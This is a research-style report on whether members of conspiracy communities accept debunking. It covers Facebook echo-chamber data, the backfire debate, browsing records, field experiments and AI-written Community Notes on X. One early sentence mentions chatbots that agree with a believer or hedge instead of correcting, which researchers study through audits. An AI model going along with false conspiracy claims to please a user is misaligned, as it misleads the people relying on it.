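# Do people in conspiracy communities accept corrections from AI?

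## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret and harmful plan of a powerful group. Some real plots fit that description, so this report uses the term only for explanations that the evidence does not support, such as the claim that NASA faked the Apollo moon landings. Debunking means giving evidence and arguments that a specific claim is false. Fact-checkers, scientists and volunteers have debunked claims in articles and posts for decades. More recently, researchers have tried using AI assistants to do this. These assistants are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language.

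Studies of debunking seem to conflict. In *Debunking in a world of tribes*, Zollo, Bessi and colleagues (2017) examined five years of Facebook records and found that only 117,736 of 9,790,906 users devoted to conspiracy pages, about 1.2 percent, had ever commented on a debunking post. Yet in a randomised trial published in 2024, and in several since, people who believed a conspiracy theory became less sure of it after discussing it with an AI. Many of them were fairly convinced beforehand. In the first study of *Just the Facts* (2026), the 1,290 participants initially gave their chosen theory an average rating of about 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

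Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The Facebook figure measures reach, the share of a group that sees a correction and attends to it. The trials measure acceptance, a fall in stated belief after a correction. In a trial, reach is nearly guaranteed because the researchers show the conversation to everyone they assign to it. Suppose a correction lowers belief by 20 points in everyone who reads it, and 1.2 percent of a community reads it. Average belief in the community then falls by about a quarter of a point, which no ordinary survey would detect.

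### From a correction to changed behaviour

For a correction to change what happens in a conspiracy community, someone has to give it, members have to see it and pay attention to it, their belief in the conspiracy theory has to weaken, the change has to last, and they have to act on it among other members. If any step fails, the community may not change. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps.

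A published fact-check always gives a correction, but a chatbot may instead agree with the user or hedge. Researchers study whether chatbots give corrections through audits, in which they put a believer's questions to chatbots and record the answers. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) is one example. Corrections can also fail to reach readers on Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which contributors write notes under other people's posts. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful, so ordinary readers may never see an accurate note.

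Platform records and web-browsing data give imperfect evidence of whether users saw a correction and paid attention to it. A comment under a debunking post is good evidence that the user noticed it. A user who didn't comment may never have had the post in their feed, or may have read every word without responding. The 1.2 percent on Facebook is therefore closer to a lower bound on reach than an estimate of it.

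Such records don't show what people believe. To find out whether belief falls after a correction, researchers have to ask people, and they need a comparison group because answers drift between surveys even without a correction. Randomised trials are strongest at measuring this kind of change.

Measuring whether the fall in belief lasts requires a second survey, and some participants never return for it. The second experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) randomised 1,042 believers: 530 to a debunking dialogue (a conversation in which the AI answers the person's own reasons), 257 to a conversation about something irrelevant and 255 to a list of information. People in the debunking group returned for the follow-up at a higher rate than the others. If stubborn believers were more likely to drop out of one group than another, comparing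 only the people who returned would be misleading. The researchers therefore computed Lee bounds, which are a most favourable and a least favourable estimate of the effect. The method removes the surplus returners from the group with the higher return rate, taking those with the strongest belief for one estimate and those with the weakest for the other.

The effect of a correction may well fade. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) reports that belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose immediately after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but had returned to its earlier level by 2012.

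Evidence on behaviour in the community is the scarcest. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (Seki, Murata and colleagues, 2026) provides some from Japanese X. On 21 October 2024, three Japanese medical societies publicly denied "shedding", the unsupported claim that people vaccinated against COVID-19 give off substances that harm the unvaccinated. National news outlets covered the denial. The researchers used 109,170 posts and 478,089 reposts from that year to compare reposting before and after it. Reposting of anti-vaccine content fell more steeply than reposting on the other side, but strongly anti-vaccine users showed no visible change of mind. Some anti-vaccine supporters stopped reposting, while previously quiet people began to repost the denials.

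That is a change in behaviour with no sign of a change in belief, and a user who stops posting may believe exactly what they did before. The change in behaviour is also hard to attribute to the correction. Posts about shedding had peaked on 3 October, when the routine vaccination programme was starting, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

### Why corrections go unseen

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already believes. When enough people on a platform do this, they can form an echo chamber, a group of users who interact almost only with content that fits one shared view. Zollo and colleagues found two echo chambers on Facebook, one around science pages and one around conspiracy pages, and concluded that users mostly ignore information that contradicts their group's view.

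"Ignore" may be too strong a word, because people can miss a correction either by avoiding it or by never coming across it, and the data don't distinguish the two. Nyhan cites browsing records from the weeks before the 2016 US election, in which most Americans who visited an untrustworthy site never opened any of the main fact-checking sites. Of those who read an untrustworthy article that fact-checkers had examined, 3 percent also read the fact-check. Some of the other 97 percent would have refused to read it, and others surely didn't know it existed. The difference matters for AI because an assistant that replies within a conversation someone is already having might reach people who didn't know about a correction, without making others any less likely to refuse it.

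Most people do not live in echo chambers. Nyhan's review of the evidence found that only a small minority read untrustworthy sites heavily. These sites made up about a fifth of the news read by Americans with the most conservative reading habits, and almost none of the news read by everyone else.

### Who counts as a believer

Scholars disagree about whether a conspiracy theory must be implausible by definition. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (2026) gives two definitions. Brotherton and French require the allegation to be unverified and relatively implausible. Douglas and Sutton require only that people believe two or more actors have secretly coordinated on something of public interest, and they allow that a theory may turn out to be true. The choice of definition matters in trials that let participants name their own theory. In the first study of *Just the Facts*,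 an AI model labelled the theories of 906 of the 1,290 participants false or mostly false. The researchers repeated their analysis on those 906 to exclude beliefs that were arguably partly right.

A larger source of confusion is that "conspiracy believers" can refer to at least three sets of people.

Someone can believe a conspiracy theory about one event without being generally inclined to believe such theories. Their circumstances can lead them to it. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?* cites research from the pandemic in which people who had suffered more economic hardship were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

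Some people are inclined to believe many conspiracy theories, a disposition psychologists call conspiracy mentality. According to *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, this is a fairly stable difference between individuals, and it extends to theories that contradict each other. For example, people who think Princess Diana faked her own death are also more likely to think she was murdered. The disposition isn't rare. *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* reports that 26.7 percent of a US sample of 5,645 agreed that there is a conspiracy behind many things in the world.

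Researchers identify active members of a conspiracy community by their behaviour. Zollo and colleagues counted a Facebook user as polarised if at least 95 percent of the user's likes went to one kind of page, either conspiracy or science. Seki and colleagues classed X users as strong anti-vaccine supporters if they reposted at least three times in a period and at least 90 percent of those reposts were of anti-vaccine posts. Neither team asked users what they believed. Many people with a conspiracy mentality have presumably never liked a conspiracy page, and some who like those pages may do it for entertainment.

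The Facebook study sampled active members, while the AI trials recruit people who will name a theory they believe and rate it in a survey. These groups overlap, but the differences between them could explain part of the gap between the two findings, apart from the difference between reach and acceptance. If a trial participant's belief in a Kennedy assassination theory drops 20 points, that tells us little about how someone who spends every evening in a group devoted to the assassination would respond.

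### The backfire effect

For about a decade, many people had a simpler explanation for why false beliefs survive. They thought that correcting a false belief strengthens it, which is called the backfire effect. If this effect were common, it would be good that corrections reach few people.

The idea comes mostly from a 2010 article by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In five experiments in 2005 and 2006, they gave undergraduates mock news stories in which a politician made a dubious claim. Some copies included a passage debunking the claim. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among people already disposed to hold it. In the famous case, conservatives who read that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had been found.

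News coverage soon treated the backfire effect, a result from two experiments, as a general fact about people, partly because it fitted what pollsters kept finding. As late as 2015, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A second version of the idea held that repeating a myth in order to deny it makes the myth more familiar and so more believable. The most cited support for this version was an unpublished study of a vaccine leaflet. The Facebook data then seemed to confirm the effect outside the laboratory. The few conspiracy users who commented on debunking posts went on to like and comment on conspiracy posts at a higher rate than before, and *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017) called this a backfire effect. But likes and comments measure activity and don't show that anyone's belief had grown stronger.

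Later experiments did not reproduce the result. *Processing political misinformation* notes that Nyhan and Reifler's own 2006 test of the Iraq correction failed to show the backfire seen in 2005. Conservatives in the 2006 test moved towards the facts. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and found no backfire on any of 52 issues, many of them among the most polarised they could find. Nyhan now calls the effect extremely rare. He attributes the persistence of false beliefs to the poor reach of corrections, their fading effects and the steady supply of false claims from political leaders.

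*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why researchers kept seeing corrections backfire. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims. Half the participants then saw corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim gained belief more often among people who saw corrections than among those who didn't. Apparent backfire was more common for claims that people rated less consistently when asked twice (the correlations between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate were −0.61 and −0.73). If ratings vary randomly, some will be higher in the second survey, and a researcher without a control group will mistake those increases for backfire.

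This reassurance is weaker for conspiracy communities. Swire-Thompson and colleagues say that neither they nor most studies reporting backfire sought out extreme conspiracy believers. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) found no backfire in two experiments but mixed evidence of it in a third, which deliberately used scenarios that would make readers doubt the correction. People who think fact-checkers are part of the conspiracy doubt every correction they issue. The Japanese data are somewhat reassuring because they come from a real community with committed members and show no surge in anti-vaccine reposting, but a count of reposts cannot rule out that private beliefs hardened.

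### Do corrections of science misinformation work at all?

A weaker worry than backfire is that corrections do nothing. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier ones, on misinformation about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. The effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, and the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26. (That is the figure after the authors fixed some coding mistakes; papers that cited the original version give 0.19.)

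Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the figure combines two different quantities. The correction effect is how much people's belief falls when they read a correction after the misinformation. The persistence effect is how far their belief remains, after the correction, above its level before they read either. Chan and Albarracin gave persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with correction effects.

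If a false story raises belief by 40 points and a correction then removes 20, the correction effect is +20, the persistence effect enters as −20, and their average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and is told the diet had no effect because the five pounds lost and the five not lost cancel out. When Simmons analysed the two effects separately in the same data, the results were 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence.

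Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, defended the pooling. They used "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, and zero on their scale means that as much misinformation persists as the correction removed. Only 28 percent of the experiments reported both quantities, so combining them let Chan and Albarracin use far more data. They also disputed how many later papers had misread the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that took it to show that corrections barely work, while Chan and Albarracin counted six. Hu, Lu and Yang independently reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, which confirms the calculations but doesn't settle how to interpret the average.

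The critics have the stronger case on acceptance. If acceptance means a fall in stated belief, the correction effect is the relevant measure, and Chan and Albarracin themselves estimate it at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. The critics' strongest point, though, is that weak and negative results are missing from the published correction effects, which suggests that researchers don't publish failed corrections and that 0.39 is too high.

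These experiments also tend to measure belief just after participants have read the false claim, and a belief a few minutes old is presumably easier to change than one somebody has argued for online for years. For conspiracy theories in particular, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pools 273 effects from 56 samples and 27,996 people. Dolan (2026) summarises the results in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reporting that fact-checking and offering an alternative explanation can both modestly reduce such beliefs.

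## What Facebook records show about conspiracy communities and debunking

The best-known evidence that conspiracy communities ignore corrections comes from Facebook. Zollo and colleagues collected every public post from 479 US pages between January 2010 and December 2014, along with the likes and comments from about 54 million people. Facebook groups that debunk conspiracy theories helped the researchers find the pages and sort them into three kinds.

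| | Science | Conspiracy | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 83 | 330 | 66 |
| Posts | 262,815 | 369,420 | 50,220 |
| Likes | 464.0 million | 145.4 million | 4.2 million |
| People who liked a post | 40.5 million | 19.4 million | 0.74 million |
| Comments | 22.1 million | 8.3 million | 0.49 million |
| People who commented | 7.2 million | 3.2 million | 0.14 million |

Some people used more than one kind of page, so they are counted in more than one column. In all, 52.8 million different people liked a post and 9.8 million commented on one.

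To decide who belonged to which community, the researchers gave each user u a polarisation score, ρ(u) = (y − x)/(y + x), where x is the number of likes the user left on science posts and y the number on conspiracy posts. Someone who likes only science posts scores −1, someone who likes only conspiracy posts scores 1, and someone who splits their likes evenly scores 0. Take a user with 38 likes on conspiracy posts and 2 on science posts. Their score is (38 − 2)/(38 + 2) = 0.9, and 95 percent of their likes went to conspiracy posts, which is just enough for the article to count them as polarised. (In *Misinformation spreading on Facebook*, two of the same researchers put the cut-off at a score of 0.95. That takes 97.5 percent of likes, so this user would fall short.)

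Most users scored close to −1 or close to 1, with few in between. Scores based on comments were split the same way. Users in the two communities liked and commented in similar patterns and stayed active for similar lengths of time, so the science readers also stayed within their own community.

Science-polarised users left 66.95 percent of the likes and 52.12 percent of the comments on debunking posts. Conspiracy-polarised users left 6.54 percent of the likes and 3.88 percent of the comments, and unpolarised users left the rest. The 1.2 percent figure comes from the same analysis, in which the researchers counted 117,736 commenters on debunking posts among 9,790,906 conspiracy-polarised users. Those commenters then became more active on conspiracy posts, while users who had never commented on a debunking post were 1.76 times as likely as those who had to stop engaging with conspiracy pages.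 Zollo and colleagues concluded that the debunking campaigns of the time did not look like the best remedy.

The records support a difference in interest between the two communities. They are much weaker evidence that believers ignored corrections they were shown, and they provide almost no evidence about whether debunking made anyone more committed.

### Who counted as a conspiracy user

The article sets no minimum number of likes, so a user who liked one conspiracy post in five years and no science posts scores 1, the same as someone who liked a thousand conspiracy posts and no science posts. Anyone with fewer than 20 likes can reach 95 percent only if all of them went to the same side. Most users probably had fewer than 20. The totals in the table average 7.5 likes per person on conspiracy posts over the five years, and the typical user left fewer because a few very active people left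 a large share of those likes.

This makes the communities look more separate than they were. If users tossed a coin to decide whether each like went to science or conspiracy, all of those with one like would look polarised, as would half of those with two and a quarter of those with three. Many users with few likes would therefore score −1 or 1 even without an echo chamber.

The real pattern surely isn't all chance, but the table allows a rough check. The number of people who liked science posts and the number who liked conspiracy posts add up to 59.9 million, but only 52.8 million different people liked anything. So at least 7.1 million people liked both kinds, which is at least 37 percent of those who liked a conspiracy post. Some of them may have liked a single NASA photograph and hundreds of posts about chemtrails (the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft). Still, that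 is a lot of overlap between two communities that the article describes as highly segregated.

The study's "conspiracy" label is also very broad. The researchers applied it to pages promoting content that mainstream media neglect. Their list includes InfoWars, 9/11 Truth Movement and Chemtrails Awareness, but also Deepak Chopra, Dr. Mehmet Oz, Astrology Answers, Young Living Essential Oils and Juicing Vegetables. Someone who liked one post from Juicing Vegetables and nothing else would score as a completely polarised conspiracy user. That person had no particular reason to visit a page about the chemtrail hoax, so their absence from it isn't evidence of how believers treat corrections.

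Liking a post also doesn't show that someone believes it. *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* covers Italian data in which conspiracy-polarised users were the more active group on parody posts, such as one reporting that chemtrails contain the active ingredient of Viagra. The researchers took this as a sign of credulity. Some of those users may well have been credulous, but others may have liked the posts because they found them funny.

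### How many commented, and how many could have

The 1.2 percent figure, which later writers have repeated as the share of conspiracy users who engaged with debunking, is almost certainly mislabelled. If conspiracy-polarised users left 3.88 percent of the 488,279 comments on debunking posts, they left about 18,900, which is too few for 117,736 people to have each left at least one.

A 2015 draft of the article suggests where the mistake came from. In its table of totals, Zollo and colleagues count 9,790,906 people who commented on any page in the dataset and 118,996 who commented on debunking pages. So the 1.2 percent is roughly the share of all commenters who commented on a debunking post.

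The correct figure for conspiracy users must be lower. At most about 18,900 of them can have commented. The published totals imply that at least 11.5 million people liked conspiracy posts but never a science post, and all of them count as polarised if there was no minimum number of likes. The share who commented is then at most 0.16 percent, or about one in 600.

Few people of any persuasion commented on debunking posts. Only 139,168 did, compared with 52.8 million who liked something in the dataset, or about one in 380. The small number of conspiracy users who commented on these posts is therefore poor evidence that they in particular were avoiding debunking.

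The two communities' shares of the likes and comments on debunking posts are better evidence, once adjusted for group size. The article doesn't give the number of users polarised towards science, but the number of people who liked each kind of page is a fair guide, and science pages had about twice as many. Science users left ten times as many likes on debunking posts as conspiracy users and 13 times as many comments, which is about five times as many likes and six times as many comments per person. Science users also gave more likes in general, at 11.5 each on their own pages, and adjusting for that reduces the per-person difference in likes to about threefold.

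A threefold to sixfold difference is still large, and it is in the direction expected from selective exposure. Part of it arises because few people press "like" on a post that calls their belief false. Another part probably comes from the debunking pages. They include Snopes, a general fact-checking site, but also pages with names like "Chemtrails are NOT real, idiots are." and "Things anti-vaxers say", which presumably entertain people who already agree. Many of the others cover only vaccines or genetically modified food, so someone who followed a UFO page would have found little there about UFOs.

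More seriously, the researchers had no record of what Facebook showed users. Debunking posts appeared on debunking pages, so a conspiracy user would normally have seen one only by following such a page or having a friend who shared the post. Few would have had such a friend, since in the Italian data at least three quarters of a polarised user's friends were polarised the same way. Many conspiracy users may therefore never have seen a debunking post.

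The researchers trained a program on 24,312 comments that people had labelled by hand as negative, neutral or positive, and used it to classify the rest. Comments on debunking posts were mostly negative, but so were comments by science-polarised users. The labellers had judged the emotional tone of each comment without its context, so a science reader's anger at a hoax would count as negative. The program was also right only about 65 percent of the time. The 2015 draft has a more useful test, in which Zollo and colleagues read samples of comments and judged whether each was for or against the post it answered. Conspiracy users were significantly more hostile than users in general. This is reasonable evidence that believers who argue with debunkers in public mostly reject what the debunkers say, but it doesn't cover people who read a post and quietly had second thoughts, because they would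 have left no comment to classify.

### Why commenters look more committed

The claim that debunking strengthens commitment rests partly on how long users stayed active. The researchers defined a user's persistence as the number of days between their first and last like, or first and last comment, on conspiracy posts. In the 2015 draft, median persistence measured by comments was 410 days for users who had commented on a debunking post and 173 days for users who had not. The researchers also used a Cox model, a standard method for comparing how quickly two groups drop out. In that model, a still-active user who had never commented on a debunking post was 1.76 times as likely to stop at any given moment as one who had. Using likes instead of comments to measure activity, they found a ratio of 2.07.

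However, users can comment only while they are still active. People who stay for years have much longer to come across a debunking post than people who leave after a week. In the model, commenting is a fixed trait that each user has from the first day, so commenters' survival time wrongly includes the period they had to stay active before they could comment.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose debunking has no effect on any of 1,000 users. Half lose interest in conspiracy pages after 10 days and half after 100 days. Each day they are active, they have a 1 in 100 chance of commenting on a debunking post. About 48 of the 500 short-stay users will comment before they leave, compared with about 317 of the 500 long-stay users. Because most commenters are long-stay users, commenters spend an average of 88 days on conspiracy pages, more than twice the 36-day average for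 everyone else, even though debunking had no effect.

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. They usually correct for it by counting each person as unexposed until the day of exposure and as exposed from then on. Zollo and colleagues did not do this. They also did not adjust for how active each user was to begin with, even though they noticed that people who commented on debunking posts commented more in general. The number of people behind the comparison may also be small, since according to the draft only 5,831 of the 117,736 commenters had been active on conspiracy pages for more than a day.

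The other evidence is that users became more active after commenting on debunking posts. Comparing users with their own earlier activity avoids the problem that commenters differ from other users, but their activity might have risen anyway. People are likely to comment on a debunking post when their interest in the subject is growing. For example, a vaccine scare in the news could lead the same person to visit an anti-vaccine page and a pro-vaccine page in one week. Facebook was also growing throughout the period. The study had no comparison group of equally active users who did not comment, followed over the same months, so it could not separate these causes from the effect of debunking. The rise is therefore weak evidence for a backfire effect, which experiments with control groups have mostly failed to find.

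### Browsing records

Web-browsing data come closer to measuring reach because they record the pages people opened, whether or not they reacted to them. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) used the records of 2,525 Americans who let the polling firm YouGov track web browsing on their computers from 7 October to 14 November 2016. About 44 percent visited at least one of 490 sites known for false or careless reporting.

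About 42 percent of those visitors opened an article on one of four large fact-checking sites, compared with 12 percent of people who had visited no untrustworthy site. If the visitors had been living in echo chambers, they should have seen fewer fact-checks than other people. The most likely explanation is that some people read a lot about politics and come across all kinds of sites. Among Trump supporters, for example, 31 percent of the lightest readers of ordinary news had visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 80 percent of the heaviest readers.

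Yet only three of the 111 people in this study who read a debunked article (3 percent) also read its fact-check. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 8 percent, but even 8 percent is low. Counting only the matching fact-check is stricter than counting any fact-check, but it is the relevant test, since reading about a politician's tax claims will not correct a belief about a murder plot. Few people seem to have looked for a fact-check, either. People visited Google within thirty seconds, as one of their next three addresses, after 2 percent of visits to untrustworthy sites and 4 percent of visits to ordinary news sites.

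The tracking covered articles that people opened but not posts they saw in their Facebook feed, because Facebook did not make feed data available. Also, people can read an untrustworthy site without belonging to a conspiracy community.

A later study, *Inattention and Differential Exposure* (Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025), examines conspiracy belief more directly by tracking one claim, that widespread fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. It again uses browsing records, from around the 2020 and 2022 elections. A large language model classified every fraud-related article that participants opened by whether it questioned the claim. In both periods, more than 80 percent of the views went to articles that questioned it.

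They also linked the 2020 records to participants' beliefs. Of the participants who denied that Joe Biden was the rightful winner, 40.6 percent had opened at least one article questioning the fraud claims, compared with 48 percent of those who accepted his victory. For dedicated fact-checks, the figures were 3.8 percent and 7.9 percent. The deniers saw less correction, but most participants in both groups had opened no article questioning the claims, and about half of each group had read nothing about the subject.

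Ordinary news articles questioning the fraud claims reached about ten times as many deniers as fact-checks did. In their Facebook study, Zollo and colleagues counted reactions only on pages devoted to debunking. If conspiracy users in 2012 also got their corrections mostly from ordinary news, the study would have missed nearly all of those corrections.

Lavigne and colleagues did find selective exposure, though milder than an echo chamber. In the 2020 data, Trump supporters who had read an article questioning the fraud claims read one that didn't question them within a week 34 percent of the time, on average, compared with 17 percent for Biden supporters. The researchers suspect that this later reading weakens the effect of the correction, and they attribute the persistence of the fraud belief to that and to inattention. This seems right for the electorate as a whole but may not hold for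 the most committed. Of the Trump supporters who read anything about fraud in 2020, 23 percent read more articles that accepted or merely reported the claims than articles that questioned them, and active members of election-fraud communities were presumably concentrated in that group.

### How common echo chambers are

Whether researchers find echo chambers depends a good deal on what they measure. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Studies of interactions, such as likes and shares, tended to find echo chambers, while studies that measured what people were exposed to, or asked them about their media use, tended not to.

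You would expect that if people see many posts they disagree with but endorse few of them. A user who reads ten posts from each side and likes only the ones they agree with will look completely isolated in a record of likes. The 2017 Facebook study relied on likes and comments, so it is the type of research most likely to find echo chambers.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on what Facebook showed its US users in 2020. Most of this content came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, although only a small part of it was news or politics. Around the time of the election, the researchers cut like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,377 consenting users. This had no measurable effect on their political attitudes or belief in false claims. The experiment looked at party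 politics rather than conspiracy communities and did not test corrections, but its result makes it harder to argue that showing people less like-minded content is enough to change their beliefs.

Search records suggest that the few people who use unreliable sites heavily mostly go to them on purpose. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) separates searches meant to reach a particular unreliable site from all other searches. In a sample weighted towards common searches, the first kind led to a visit to an unreliable site about 93 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for other searches.

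These findings suggest that most people, including most who hold some conspiracy belief, are not cut off from corrections. They read little on the subject and seldom come across the correction that would apply to them. A much smaller number deliberately seek out sources that agree with them, forming what Guess and colleagues call deep but narrow echo chambers. National averages reveal little about this group, because a few percent of the population could live in a real echo chamber without changing the averages much.

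### What has changed on Facebook since 2014

The Facebook records end before most of the company's efforts against misinformation began. *Dealing with digital misinformation* (Zollo, 2019) notes that users at the time could only like, comment on or share a post. Someone who wanted to show anger at a debunking post had to write a comment, because Facebook did not add the angry face and four other reactions until 2016.

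In December 2016 Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers. When they rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and attached the fact-check, so believers could see the correction without visiting a debunking page. The company also changed which communities people could find. In 2018 it reordered the feed to favour friends and family over pages, and it removed the main InfoWars pages. In 2020 it banned pages and groups devoted to QAnon, the theory that a secret ring of child abusers controls the US government. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, ended the fact-checking programme in the United States and began replacing it with a version of Community Notes.

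All of this makes it unsafe to apply the 2010 to 2014 figures to Facebook today, and nobody outside the company can easily produce new ones. Zollo's team could download likes from millions of named accounts because Facebook then allowed anyone with an account to do so. Facebook closed most of that access in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused its users' data. In 2024 Meta also shut CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to follow public posts, and directed them to a more restricted library that does not show which user liked what. Researchers can no longer collect the data needed to repeat the study with a minimum number of likes, a narrower list of conspiracy pages and a proper comparison group.

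## Field studies of corrections that people did not ask for

A believer who never visits a debunking page can still receive a correction if someone replies to their post or attaches a note to it. Field studies test these corrections on real platforms, where people can ignore them or argue with them. Most of these studies recorded what people posted or shared afterwards, and very few measured their beliefs.

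### Replies from strangers and views from the other side

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues used automated accounts that looked human to reply to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. Each automated account was at least three months old and had at least 1,000 followers. The researchers worded the replies mildly, expressing uncertainty about the article and mentioning a Snopes page that listed the headline as false.

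The quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1 percent over the next 24 hours, according to MIT News. Their retweets also became more partisan and more toxic, but the posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly. One possible reason is that a public correction makes people think about their side and their standing rather than accuracy.

One percent is small, but an AI could send millions of such replies, so the direction of the effect matters. The experiment is a reasonable argument against having an AI scold strangers in public. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that answers a person's own arguments, because everyone got roughly the same short message and a link. It also didn't measure belief in the corrected story, so someone could have accepted that the story was false and still retweeted something worse later.

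In 2018 the Brazilian fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos ran an openly automated Twitter bot called Fátima that looked for links to false stories and replied to the people who posted them. Poynter (2018) reported that within a few months the bot had scanned more than 12,000 links and sent nearly 2,500 replies. It was evidently feasible to deliver corrections to people who don't follow fact-checkers well before chatbots, but the number of replies doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

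The other well-known experiment exposed people to opposing opinions rather than corrections. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and opinion leaders on the other side. About 65 percent of the Democrats and 57 percent of the Republicans accepted.

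Republicans offered the liberal bot ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans who weren't offered it. Democrats offered the conservative bot moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The article also reports an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every question about the bot's posts, and describes the effect as growing with compliance. The 0.12 estimate is safer because this growth is mostly arithmetic. The method attributes the total effect among everyone offered the bot to only the people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance produces a larger effect per person.

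Bail and colleagues say they did not design the study to evaluate factual corrections. The later Facebook experiment that cut like-minded content by a third found no change in political attitudes in either direction, so the Republican result may not generalize. The Republican result does suggest a risk that people will take an uninvited correction from an AI as a message from the other party. This could easily happen with conspiracy theories, since many have a partisan audience.

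### How AI programs came to write Community Notes

Community Notes puts a correction under the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it, which avoids the awkwardness of a stranger correcting someone in the replies. Until September 2025 only people wrote the notes. X then let outside developers connect AI programs to the system and admitted the first on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and their colleagues work on the system at SpaceXAI, which runs it.

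An AI writer receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by publicly asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. It researches the claim and drafts a note. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 latest drafts before raters can see its notes. The checks test whether the links work, whether the language is abusive and whether the note addresses the claim without giving an opinion. The writer's daily limit then depends on its record, so a writer with a net success rate of 10 percent is allowed 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent is allowed 500. Raters see that the note is labeled as written by AI, and X uses only their ratings to decide whether to display it.

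The share of displayed notes written by AI grew quickly. Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception, put it at 11 percent in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January 2026. It found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May. By June, SpaceXAI's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52 percent by itself, and 59 percent of posts with a displayed note had one written by AI.

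Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. The number of notes displayed per day rose 86 percent between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026, and in June, 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. But a human might have written one if the AI hadn't done so first. If the June shares still held in September, then for every 100 notes displayed a year earlier there were now 186, and people wrote at most 89 of them. So AI writers seem to have added many notes while also replacing some human ones.

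### How raters on the left and right judge AI notes

The best comparison comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X infers each rater's political position from their past ratings, which let Li and Bakker compare groups. This table gives the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

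| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes to the human ones, and raters more often marked the AI notes as well sourced and less often as argumentative. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, the advantage was among the clearest on posts about health and about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, probably because good sources on those subjects are easy to find. The program's typical mistake was correcting jokes and opinions, and raters marked its notes as unnecessary more often than human ones.

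The advantage of AI notes over human notes shrinks towards the political extremes. Li and Bakker fitted a curve to the individual ratings, in which the AI advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f², where f is the rater's position, negative on the left and positive on the right. Raters above 0.15 count as right-leaning. The advantage falls to zero at about f = 0.55 on the right and f = −1.0 on the left, so strongly right-leaning raters would be expected to prefer human notes. The exact crossing points depend on the chosen shape of the curve, but the decline is clear and makes it less likely that AI notes will persuade the most committed people.

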